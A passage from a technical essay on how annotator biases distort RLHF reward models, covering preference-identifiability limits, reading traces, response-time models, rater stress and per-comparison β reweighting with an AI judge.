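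Any explanation of an annotator's behaviour, including the true one, combines a planner with a reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so a program for the behaviour alone need hardly be longer than a program for the explanation. Adding a few lines to the behaviour program gives an explanation in which the annotator acts from habit and wants nothing. Adding a few different lines gives one in which the annotator perfectly maximises a reward that is 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for everything else. These empty explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and also takes very little code, so simplicity can't separate someone's real preferences from their exact opposite.

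The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of their choices would have to include that difference. The claim that the true explanation is longer is a conjecture supported by examples. The result also assumes a programming language that can express basic operations briefly.

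Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as a sensible way to pursue it. We can't derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. People make them constantly and often agree on them. For example, most observers would assume that a driver who misses an exit wanted to take it.

RLHF already relies on such an assumption through the Bradley-Terry model, under which annotators are more likely to choose what they value more. Few people would object to ruling out an annotator who always chooses what they value least. But the model also counts every consistent leaning as a preference, even if it comes from a bias. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, criticise this picture of people as noisy but unbiased.

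### Two annotators who make the same choices

The theorem's strangest explanations are easy to dismiss, but two plausible explanations can also fit the same choices. Ana values accuracy plus w times assertiveness. Ben values only accuracy, but assertive wording sways him with strength w. The first section's formula for a biased annotator describes both, with accuracy as the score and w as the weight on confident wording.

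In the painkiller example, suppose that output B, with the wrong dose, is 1 point less accurate than output A and 2 points more assertive, and that w is 0.8. With β at 1, the log-odds of choosing B are −1 + 1.6 = 0.6, so Ana and Ben each choose the wrong dose 65% of the time.

A reward model trained on either person's choices learns to score B 0.6 points higher than A. That is correct for Ana, but by Ben's values B should score 1 point lower than A. Training amplifies this difference. At an optimisation pressure of 5, the learned scores multiply the odds of B against A by about 20, whereas Ben's own values would divide them by about 148.

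More comparisons would not help. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that an annotator is like Ben. Ana and Ben are equally likely to make any given choice, so after ten million comparisons the chance is still 30%. Longer rankings would not help either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that developers need rankings of at least three outputs to identify the mix of preferences in a varied group of annotators. But if Ana and Ben rank outputs by the same sums, their rankings match too.

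Researchers can simulate this bias, as in *ABC-Align* (2026), which generates biased labels from a true reward plus a bias of adjustable strength. They can identify the bias only because they added it.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the theorem, points out that if two scientific theories always predict the same results, either can be used for prediction. Similarly, a developer who only wanted to predict choices could treat Ana and Ben as the same person. The difference between them matters in training because the scores determine what the policy is trained to write.

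One could also deny the distinction by adopting the economic theory of revealed preference, which assumes that people choose rationally and derives their preferences from their choices. Ben would then count as preferring assertive answers. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as an often useful approximation, but they object that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean a person wanted to fail. If Ben learned that an answer's tone had led him to choose a wrong dose, he would want to take the choice back. Ana might not, because she had weighed the dose against the tone.

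### Biases that show up in the choices

Some errors do leave a trace in comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, modelled annotators whose attention varies from pair to pair. The log-odds that they choose A over B are

d + β(value of A − value of B).

Here β measures attention to that particular pair and is close to zero when the difference is hard to notice. The default d is a tendency to choose one output for some other reason, such as a familiar format.

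If annotators choose an output 65% of the time, the log-odds of that choice are 0.6. The output could be better by 0.6, with attention (β) at 1 and no default. It could also be better by 6, with annotators barely noticing the difference (β at 0.1). Or it could be worse by 1, with β at 1 and a default of 1.6 in its favour. Xing proved that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly.

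An even split is just as ambiguous, because the outputs may be equally good or the annotators may have missed a large difference. The reward model gives the outputs nearly equal scores either way. More labels can reveal a difference that people notice only slightly, but when attention (β) is low, the minimum number needed grows with the inverse square of β, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels.

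Uneven attention can make choices inconsistent with one another. In Xing's example, outputs A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the fault in C is most obvious next to B. Most annotators choose the better output in each pair. But the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so consistent scores would put A ahead of C by 2.4, while the observed log-odds for A over C are only 0.4. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to B.

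Xing looked for contradictions of this kind in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 models. The contradictions accounted for 4.2% of the squared variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with only random error (p = 0.008). Pooling votes from different people and prompts can also produce contradictions, so the result doesn't show that inattention was the cause.

Ben's bias does not make his choices contradict each other. His attraction to assertive wording depends on the difference in assertiveness between two outputs, just as his judgment of accuracy depends on the difference in accuracy, so the two add up to consistent scores. Xing gives the general form of this case and notes that Bradley-Terry scores represent it exactly. A developer therefore cannot tell from a perfect fit to the data whether annotators share a bias like Ben's.

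### The cost of a wrong model of the annotator

Any assumption about annotators will be partly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much a small error in the model of the person affects the inferred reward. They used demonstrations, where a person performs a task, instead of comparisons. They also assumed that the data would identify a single reward function if the model of the person were correct, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

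Their first result is that, in tasks with continuous actions, a model of a person can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a very wrong inference about what the person values. In their example, a person picking a number between 0 and 1 values low numbers but is irrationally drawn to a tiny interval next to 1. An observer who assumes the person has no such quirk sees a single choice, the number 1, and concludes that the person values high numbers. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, so the observer's model can be arbitrarily close to correct.

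This example needs a bias aimed at precisely the action that the observer happens to see. Hong and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice, and they proved a more reassuring result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of something makes a person less likely to take an action, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

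where the divergence measures how far the person's behaviour is from the model's predictions, and c measures how sharply the behaviour points to one reward. If the divergence halves, so does the limit on the error. The condition can fail even in simple navigation tasks, but many of the biases they simulated seemed to satisfy it.

The researchers also tested the idea with ten people who played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then tried to infer the landing pad's location from the policy's behaviour. The error in the inferred location fell as they changed their model of the pilot from a near-perfect one to one that flew like the players.

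Ben's case follows the same pattern. If w were 0.1, he would choose the more assertive of two equally accurate outputs 52.5% of the time when they differed by 1 point in assertiveness. The reward model's mistake would also be small, a weight of 0.1 on assertiveness instead of 0. But the divergence in the bound measures how Ben's behaviour differs from that of an unbiased person with his true values, so a developer who doesn't know those values can't calculate it. The bound is a good reason to improve models of annotators, but a developer can't use it to check whether the current model is good enough.

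In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases but treated them as merely noisy when inferring their rewards. For larger biases, the inferred rewards were sometimes less accurate than the initial guess made before observing any behaviour.

### Modelling a known bias

If researchers know the form of a bias, they can include it in the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation. They represented temptation by multiplying the value of a reward after a delay of t by 1/(1 + kt), so the simulated person gives in to nearby treats.

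In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone ends up at a donut shop on two trips. On a third, they take a long route that avoids passing a donut shop and end up at a vegetarian café. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The researchers' own model gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. When they showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% (27 people) agreed, which is too close to an even split to confirm much. Because the traveller was fictional, the model could be checked only against people's opinions.

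The method avoids the impossibility result by allowing only a few kinds of planner. The person's route can then help distinguish temptation from a lasting preference, because only temptation depends on how close the donut shop is. But a route can still have several explanations. If a noodle shop on the long route is closed, the person may have gone that way because they wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed. To distinguish Ben from Ana similarly, a developer would need to vary something that affects a bias towards assertive wording but not a liking for it.

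### Learning an unknown bias

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with a neural network. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones, on small grids. They then inferred the rewards and calculated how much of the maximum true reward a policy would earn by pursuing the inferred ones.

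| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward, on average |
|---|---|
| Chooses perfectly | 67.0% |
| Noisy but unbiased | 79.7% |
| Unknown bias, learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Unknown bias, learned by starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Unknown bias, learned without either kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. When the network had to learn the planner and the rewards together from an arbitrary starting point, it learned almost nothing useful about the rewards. It could learn about them once it had either tasks with known rewards or the assumption that people are close to optimal.

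Even the successful network recovered less reward than an exact planner when the demonstrator chose perfectly. The planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, and the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. This loss is about 11 percentage points, and learning the bias gained about 10 over assuming noisy but unbiased choices, so Shah and colleagues' claim that the loss dwarfs the benefit seems too strong. Both figures come from simulations, so they are weak evidence about the balance with real people.

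People may also change while an observer is watching. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied people who are still learning to act well. They proved guarantees for some ways of inferring such a person's preferences and showed that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

### When irrational choices reveal more

An observer who correctly models a person's bias can sometimes learn more about their preferences from biased choices than from perfectly rational ones. Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver behind a slower car. A driver who plans perfectly might make the same manoeuvre whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver might start to overtake on the wrong side if they care about speed, but stay in lane if they don't. An observer who knows the driver is short-sighted can therefore use the manoeuvre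 to infer whether they care about speed. In simulations on small random tasks, seven of eight kinds of irrationality had at least one setting at which inference was more accurate than with a perfectly rational person, given enough data.

Random error in comparisons has the same benefit, because an annotator who never erred would always choose the better output, however small the margin. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference and a 95% preference correspond to different margins. Similarly, a developer who knew Ben's w could subtract w times the difference in assertiveness and recover his judgment of accuracy. But the developer would have to get w from a source other than Ben's choices, and any detector of biased choices also needs information from outside those choices.

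### Evidence from outside the comparisons

The easiest way to get more evidence is to ask people what their criteria are. Ana would say that she likes assertive answers, and Ben that only accuracy matters. But such statements are also behaviour, and biases can affect them too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values, and others in which people failed to recognise their own biases. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because experimenters who ask real people for their reward functions can't know whether the answers are correct. Ben may also have accepted accuracy as the criterion only because the instructions named it.

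Untimed review is one way to vary the bias. If Ben is swayed because he has no time to check the dose, extra time should lower his w but not Ana's. If his w fell from 0.8 to 0.1, he would choose the wrong dose 31% of the time instead of 65%. But he might still be biased if his w stayed the same, since people with unlimited time also miss errors. If it fell, he might instead have changed his mind about tone on a second reading. Treating the slower judgment as the true one is a normative assumption, though a fairly safe one when the question is whether a dose is correct.

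Items with known answers separate Ana from Ben only if the question is narrow enough. If a developer asks which output is better, Ana can knowingly choose the assertive wrong answer, so her choices still match Ben's. If the developer asks which output is more accurate, Ana can set aside her liking for assertiveness, while Ben is still swayed by it. Over 100 items like the painkiller pair, Ana would be right about 73 times and Ben about 35. Hosking's crowdworkers were asked this narrower kind of question, and they missed most factual errors in assertive text.

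To correct Ben's other choices, the developer must then assume that w is the same where there is no answer key. Shah and colleagues made a similar assumption, that people plan the same way in similar tasks. They called it strong because people probably use different shortcuts in different areas. For example, Ben might be easily swayed on medical questions but hardly at all on cooking.

A planted item is an intervention because the developer creates the situation instead of waiting for it. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what interventions can reveal about users who choose repeatedly between options and learn from the results. Suppose a user mistakes 20% of failures for successes. An option that works half the time then seems to work 60% of the time. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does work 60% of the time, so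 a developer cannot tell the two apart from their choices, however many are recorded.

An observer who can make an option fail can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount failures of something they already trust. A biased user would keep choosing the option after enough forced failures to make an unbiased user switch. The same test would not detect the bias of a user who overlooks some successes but notices every failure, because forced failures would affect that user's beliefs as they would an unbiased user's. The observer therefore needs some idea of the bias before choosing a test.

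Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob bets as if his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. In this case, opposite motives lead to the same move. Someone who could see whether Alice's decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which motive she had, provided they understood what they were seeing.

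## Reading traces and working conditions as evidence of error

Annotation software can record which words someone read before making a choice, how long they took, and what they had judged just before. A developer can use these records to find people who chose without reading both outputs, but it is much harder to use them to find wrong choices by people who did read both.

### How annotators read two answers

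*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked annotators' reading by blurring all the text on the screen, so that people had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. The researchers recruited 300 people online to judge 1,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. Each person judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair.

The software recorded when the mouse entered and left each piece of text. The researchers counted a word as read if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds, and a section (the prompt or one of the answers) as read if the mouse spent at least a second there. They counted a return to a section after visiting another as re-reading.

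People re-read something in 54% of trials. In 38.4% of trials they re-read the answer they chose, and in 25.4% they re-read the one they rejected. They also skipped more words in the rejected answer (22 on average, against 16 in the chosen one), mostly near the end, so many seem to have made up their minds partway through.

Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other (p = 0.001), while going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed (p = 0.002). The paper defines going back and forth as at least one return, but its results describe it as at least two. The difference matters because a single return may be a last check, while repeated returns may mean that the annotator can't decide.

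Annotators who disagreed also read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and moved between sections slightly more often (2.56 times against 2.42). The share of words they read was nearly the same. These differences are too small to identify unreliable individuals. The true differences may be larger, because the researchers compared pairs of annotators. When two people choose one answer and a third chooses the other, each member of the majority belongs to one pair that agrees and one that disagrees, so their reading habits count in both groups.

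The researchers randomised which answer appeared first and found no bias towards either position (p = 0.59). With nearly 3,000 choices, they would probably have detected an overall bias of three percentage points. Individual annotators could still have favoured one position if others favoured the opposite position equally often.

### Agreement as the yardstick

De Langis and colleagues had no set of correct answers, so they measured whether annotators agreed with each other. Overall agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

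The link between re-reading and agreement doesn't show that re-reading makes people more accurate, because a shared bias also produces agreement. Suppose three annotators choose the confident answer with the wrong painkiller dose, and each looks at it once more before submitting. They have re-read it and they agree, but none of them has checked the dose, and they may all have skipped it if it was in the final sentence. Of the people who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last, and looking at that answer again is unlikely to reveal that the other one was better.

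Going back and forth between two answers is also an unclear sign of error. If the answers are nearly equal, even careful annotators would hesitate and disagree with each other, so the trace may reflect how close the answers are more than how carefully the annotator judged them.

Reading traces give firmer evidence when someone barely looked at an answer. The researchers discarded the 1.9% of trials in which people read less than a tenth of the words, although some of these may have been accidental clicks. A choice made after so little reading could still be right, but it isn't a considered comparison of the two answers. The blurred screen also changes how people read. Some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down, and others said it helped them focus, so ordinary annotators may skim more than the participants did.

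### What response time can reveal

Psychologists have a standard account of why close decisions take longer, the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the balance reaches a threshold in favour of one of them. If v is how much better output A seems than output B, and a is the threshold, the evidence after time t is

evidence = vt + random noise.

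The person chooses A if the evidence reaches a, and B if it reaches −a. This gives two formulas:

P(A chosen over B) = logistic(2av)

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av),

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. When v is zero, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β equal to 2a, so a more cautious annotator, with a higher threshold, makes more consistent choices but takes longer.

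The table applies these formulas to invented annotators, with time in arbitrary units.

| Annotator and pair | v | a | Chooses the output that seems better | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, large difference | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Careful, small difference | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Hasty, small difference | 0.5 | 0.7 | 67% | 0.47 |

The careful annotator takes almost twice as long when the difference is small, but the hasty annotator decides the close pair as fast as the careful one decides the easy pair. A fast answer may therefore mean that the difference was clear or that the person settled for little evidence. One choice and its time can't distinguish these explanations, but repeating the items could. The careful annotator would give the same answer to the easy pair 96% of the time, while the hasty one would do so for the close pair only 56% of the time.

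Even perfect timing data would not distinguish Ana, who likes assertive answers, from Ben, who is misled by them. If assertive wording adds equally to the evidence for each of them, v is the same for both. If they also have the same threshold, they make the same choices in the same time. Ben may choose the wrong dose quickly because the confident answer seems clearly better to him.

### Learning from choices and times together

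Response times are most useful for measuring how strong a preference is. In the table's first row, doubling v from 2 to 4 would raise the share of choices for the better-seeming output only from 98.2% to 99.97%, a difference too small to detect in most datasets, but it would cut the average time by almost half. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this information about preference strength in simulations based on three datasets of real people's choices and times. Adding the times made the paper's algorithm better at finding each person's favourite option.

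Decision times can also help when annotators want different things. Suppose nine people slightly prefer A (v = 0.2) and one strongly prefers B (v = −3). The average preference is −0.12, in favour of B. But with a threshold of 1, they choose A 54% of the time, and a reward model trained on these choices scores A higher. The dissenter decides about three times as fast as the others, which is a sign of a stronger preference that the choices alone don't show.

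Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if each annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. Their method gives fast choices more weight. They tested it on 98 people's decisions between a smaller payment today and a larger one later, comparing the pooled estimate with the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, the pooled estimate levelled off at about 0.994 with choices alone and reached 0.998 with response times, a modest gain. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that choices with response times are enough to adapt a reward model to a new type of annotator, while choices alone are not always enough.

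The proof by Echenique and colleagues assumes that everyone has the same threshold, but they acknowledge that caution may vary between people or over time. If it does, the method could treat hasty answers as strong preferences and give careless annotators extra influence.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this by comparing each annotator's times only with that annotator's other times. It trains the reward model to give larger margins to the choices a person made faster. In simulations, it matched ordinary training with 61–83% of the data. The benefit depended on knowing who had made each choice. In the drift-diffusion simulation, accuracy was 76.3% with choices alone and 77.7% when the method compared times within groups of similar speed. Pooling times across the groups reduced accuracy to 69.9%, which was worse than ignoring times altogether.

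The method did poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of judgments by 227 annotators, even though the researchers grouped the times by annotator and text length. They suggest that the times were uninformative because annotators spent part of them answering extra questions and writing justifications, as well as making the choice.

Reading causes a similar problem. At the speeds de Langis and colleagues measured, two answers of average length take about a minute and a half to read, which could easily hide a difference of a few seconds in deciding time. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) got better results on pairs of images when they included response times, but they simulated both the choices and the times. They note that for language, the time people need before they start deciding may depend on the text. None of these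 studies has shown that real response times improve a reward model for text.

### Stress as a possible shared bias

A person's threshold and judgment may also change during the working day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress or distress could shift many annotators' choices in the same direction. They suggest people under strain may favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and are slow to move on to advice. This hypothesis is testable, but they have not measured any such effect.

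Their formal argument begins with the share of judgments made under strain, f, and the change that strain makes to the chance of choosing output A, δ. If the chance would otherwise be P₀, then across the whole dataset it is

P₀ + fδ.

If strain raises the chance of choosing A from 50% to 65%, and annotators make a fifth of their judgments under strain, the overall chance is 53%. The reward model then learns a margin of log(53/47), or 0.12 points, in favour of A. At an optimisation pressure of 5, training multiplies the odds of A by about 1.8. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not reduce the shift of three percentage points.

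Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If annotators work in groups of n and judgments within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judgments is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, this divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators who each judge one pair provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. The margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 14, far too wide to detect a 3-point shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as illustrations, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

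The argument describes what would follow if strain shifted annotators' choices, but it isn't evidence that strain does so. Most of the evidence for harsh conditions comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have reported disturbing material, low pay and little support. Some annotators may move between that work and preference comparisons, or see distressing prompts in the comparisons themselves. Strain could also affect people differently, leading some to prefer comforting answers and others the shortest ones, in which case much of the effect would cancel out.

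### The proposed audit

Since outsiders rarely have access to annotators' records, the proposed audit looks for signs of the bias in finished models. It uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories: trauma, loneliness, neutral factual questions, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software measures features such as how often and how early an answer validates the user's feelings, and the ratio of validation to suggestions and referrals.

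If the hypothesis is right, the comforting style will be strongest on distressing prompts and weak on neutral ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast this with a model trained to be generally warm, which they assume would be warmer on every kind of prompt. The hypothesis could pass this test even if it were false, because a model trained by well-rested annotators should also comfort a grieving user more than someone asking for the boiling point of water.

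The planned pilot study would compare three training stages of Tülu 3, an open model. It would test only whether the measurements are reliable and can detect differences in style. It could not detect the effect of human strain, partly because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for one of the stages. The authors accept that showing that strain is a cause would require annotators' own records or a controlled experiment.

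Their most direct prediction is that annotators favour validating answers more as they see more distressing material. To test this, a developer could give annotators the same pairs in random order and compare their choices after distressing prompts with their choices after neutral ones. Without random order, a change late in a session might only be due to differences in the later pairs. An experiment that deliberately exposed people to distressing material would also need ethical review.

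### Records to keep during collection

Each of these checks needs information that a file of chosen and rejected outputs doesn't contain.

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Do annotators favour one position? | which output appeared first or on the left |
| Was a choice fast for this person? | an annotator code, and the times when the outputs appeared and the person chose |
| Did the person read both outputs? | a reading trace |
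| Do choices change during a session? | the order of items, session times and breaks |
| Do many annotators change together? | dates, work groups, recent tasks and versions of the instructions |

These records also make a bias easier to find. In the example of strain, a developer who knew which judgments people made under strain could look for the full 15-point difference. Detecting it with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 170 independent judgments of each kind. Without those records, the developer would have to compare the mixed dataset with another collected under better conditions and look for a 3-point difference, which would take about 4,300 judgments in each dataset.

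Developers can't recover reading traces or working conditions later from the outputs. They could pay new people to judge the same pairs, but the new records would describe only the new annotators. A single timestamp for each submission is only a partial substitute, because the time between two submissions may include breaks as well as reading and deciding.

Echenique and colleagues report that standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times, although recording them costs almost nothing. Reading traces cost more to collect because the blurred screen slows people down, so a developer might collect them for only a sample of the work. De Langis and colleagues warn that detailed records of behaviour can also identify people. They obtained their participants' consent and anonymised the data before analysing it. A developer who wants to follow the same annotator across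 sessions would have to keep and protect a code that links the records.

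## Giving less weight to choices that look biased

Developers can use records of how annotators worked to identify doubtful choices, but they must still decide how to handle them. Discarding a doubtful choice loses useful data if the annotator was right, while keeping it may teach the reward model a mistake. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI judge to estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, then gives suspicious choices less influence in training. The paper evaluates this method against correct answers fixed by the test designers.

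### A separate β for each comparison

Instead of setting β to 1 throughout, Horter and colleagues calculate a value for each comparison:

β = logistic(k(θ − D)).

Here D is the judge's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely the choice is to reflect a bias. β is one half when D equals the threshold θ, and k sets how abruptly β falls as D rises. For example, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, β is 0.95 when D = 0.2 and 0.05 when D = 0.8. D depends on the annotator's choice as well as the question. In the painkiller example, two annotators who saw the same pair might get different values of D, 0.8 for choosing the wrong dose and 0.2 for choosing the right one.

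The loss for one comparison is −log logistic(βm), where m is the reward margin. Its slope shows how hard the comparison pulls on the scores:

slope = −β / (1 + e^(βm)).

When the two outputs have equal scores, the slope is −β/2, so a choice with a β of 0.95 has 19 times the effect of one with a β of 0.05. The slope is negative for every positive β, so training raises the chosen output's score relative to the other's. When β is zero, the choice has no effect. The method can therefore ignore a biased choice, but it can't count that choice in favor of the other output.

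In the first section's example, 80% of annotators chose the wrong dose, and a reward model trained in the usual way scores it 1.39 points above the right one. With the illustrative values, four choices of the wrong dose have a combined β of 0.19, against 0.95 for the one correct choice, and the loss is lowest when the right dose scores about 2.3 points higher. In general, the better output scores higher if the β of each choice for it is larger than the β of each choice against it by a factor greater than the ratio of choices against it to choices for it. Here β is 20 times as large for the correct choice, and the wrong choices outnumber it 4 to 1. Some annotators still have to choose correctly, because if all of them had chosen the wrong dose, no positive β would put the right one ahead.

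Lowering β equally for everyone would not help either, because it widens the gap between scores without changing their order. With β at 0.05 for both choices, the loss on the painkiller pair is lowest when the wrong dose scores nearly 30 points higher than the right one. Training would rarely produce a gap that large, but the wrong dose would still score higher.

### Three biased choices for every sound one

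The larger of the two datasets, CogBias, has about 30,000 test cases. Horter and colleagues used 29 of its 30 biases and left out stereotyping, which they regard as a social bias. The smaller one, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, including the conjunction fallacy. In the classic example of that fallacy, Linda is a bright, outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller.

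The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the one typical of the bias. They made up the annotators' choices, favoring the biased answer three to one. They then trained a reward model and a policy, both starting from the open model Mistral 7B, and counted how often the policy answered new questions correctly.

On CogBias, the policy trained with varying β was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model and only about 1.7% for policies trained with a fixed β. Such low accuracy is expected when the biased answer usually won in the training data. Policies trained with β set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or to a random value for each question, did about as badly, as expected from the calculation for a uniformly low β. The next table shows how accuracy on CogBias changed with the mix of choices.

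| Sound to biased choices | β fixed at 1 | β varying with D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so at five to one the method did little more than undo the damage. A second model, Qwen3 8B, improved less, from 45.8% before training to 60.0% with varying β. The debiased Mistral policy did about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a general test of common misconceptions, so the training does not seem to have harmed its other knowledge.

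On BRU, varying β led to 49.2% correct answers, compared with 9 to 10% for fixed β. That was 8.3 percentage points more than the untrained model, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions. The 49.2% is also no better than guessing, even though the judge for this dataset, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, identified the more biased answer 98% of the time. Apparently, a good judge is not enough when the reward model has few questions to learn from.

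### How much of the result comes from the judge

For CogBias, the judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023. It compared the two answers in both orders and correctly identified the more biased one in 82.2% of pairs. The benefit of varying β depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. Compared with fixed β, varying it raised the policy's accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time.

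The 82.2% figure includes the effect of a calibration step. Horter and colleagues tested the judge on 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its scores for any bias where it tended to pick the wrong answer. For CogBias, they also chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct answers from biased ones. Twenty examples per bias is not many, but labelling them requires knowing the correct answers. Without these examples, a judge that was reliably wrong about a bias would have strengthened that bias.

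The chosen values of k and θ make the change in weight less gradual than the formula suggests. For CogBias, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β falls from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rises from 0.3 to 0.5. For BRU, k was 100, so β falls by the same amount when D rises by only 0.06, which is close to a rule that keeps or discards each choice.

Every CogBias question in the training data came with choices in both directions. If training discards the choices the judge labels as biased, the remaining choices mostly reflect the judge's own verdict, and the annotators contribute little. With equal numbers of sound and biased choices, the policy's accuracy was 82.7%, almost the same as the judge's. That may be a coincidence, but the tests did not include the obvious comparison, a reward model trained directly on the judge's verdicts. In real data most pairs have only one choice, so the method would keep mainly the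 choices on which annotator and judge agree.

Horter and colleagues tested a less accurate judge by adding random noise to its scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, then recalculating β. On average, a correct verdict still helped more than a wrong one hurt, though the ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12. They did not train new models on these noisy scores, and random noise is an easier problem than systematic error, for judges as for annotators. AI judges make systematic errors too, and one that rates confident wording as more trustworthy might give the wrong dose a D of 0.2 and the right dose 0.8. The wrong dose would then come out ahead even if 80% of annotators had chosen correctly, because a 20-fold difference in β outweighs a four-to-one majority.

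### From the Linda problem to ordinary comparisons

The simulated annotators are a reasonable test of the mathematics, but they made one known kind of error on each question. Real annotators mix biases with values, slips and misread instructions, and nobody has tested whether a judge can separate these. The test biases are also among the most discussed in psychology, and Horter and colleagues expect that language models learn to recognise such biases from their training text. Recognising that an annotator preferred a painkiller answer for its tone is harder, and a judge that could do it reliably would probably have to know the correct dose. In that case, as with the penalty for agreement, the developer could often reward accuracy directly.

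A small test checked whether training on one dataset helps with another. A model trained on BRU answered 44.3% of CogBias questions about anchoring (relying too heavily on the first piece of information) correctly, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. The improvement is statistically significant, but both scores are below chance, and both datasets consist of textbook problems.

Horter and colleagues also raise a moral objection to their own approach. It seems paternalistic for a language model to decide what people really prefer after they have explicitly said something else. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. They add that mental shortcuts may serve people well, but a model should not pass them on to users who may accept its answers with little questioning.

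The reply is convincing for the Linda problem, because almost anyone who accepts the rules of probability would withdraw their answer once they saw the mistake. It is much weaker for matters of taste, because experiments can show that confident wording misleads many people, but not that it misled a particular annotator. A judge given only annotators' choices can't distinguish Ana, who likes assertive answers, from Ben, who is misled by them. Lowering β for both reduces the effect of Ben's mistake, but also gives less weight to Ana's real preference. If annotators are supposed to represent the public, as in Coyne's authority model, it also discounts some people's votes. A developer could instead use the judge to flag suspicious comparisons, then give annotators more time to reconsider them and decide whether to change their answers.

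### Losses that assume random flips

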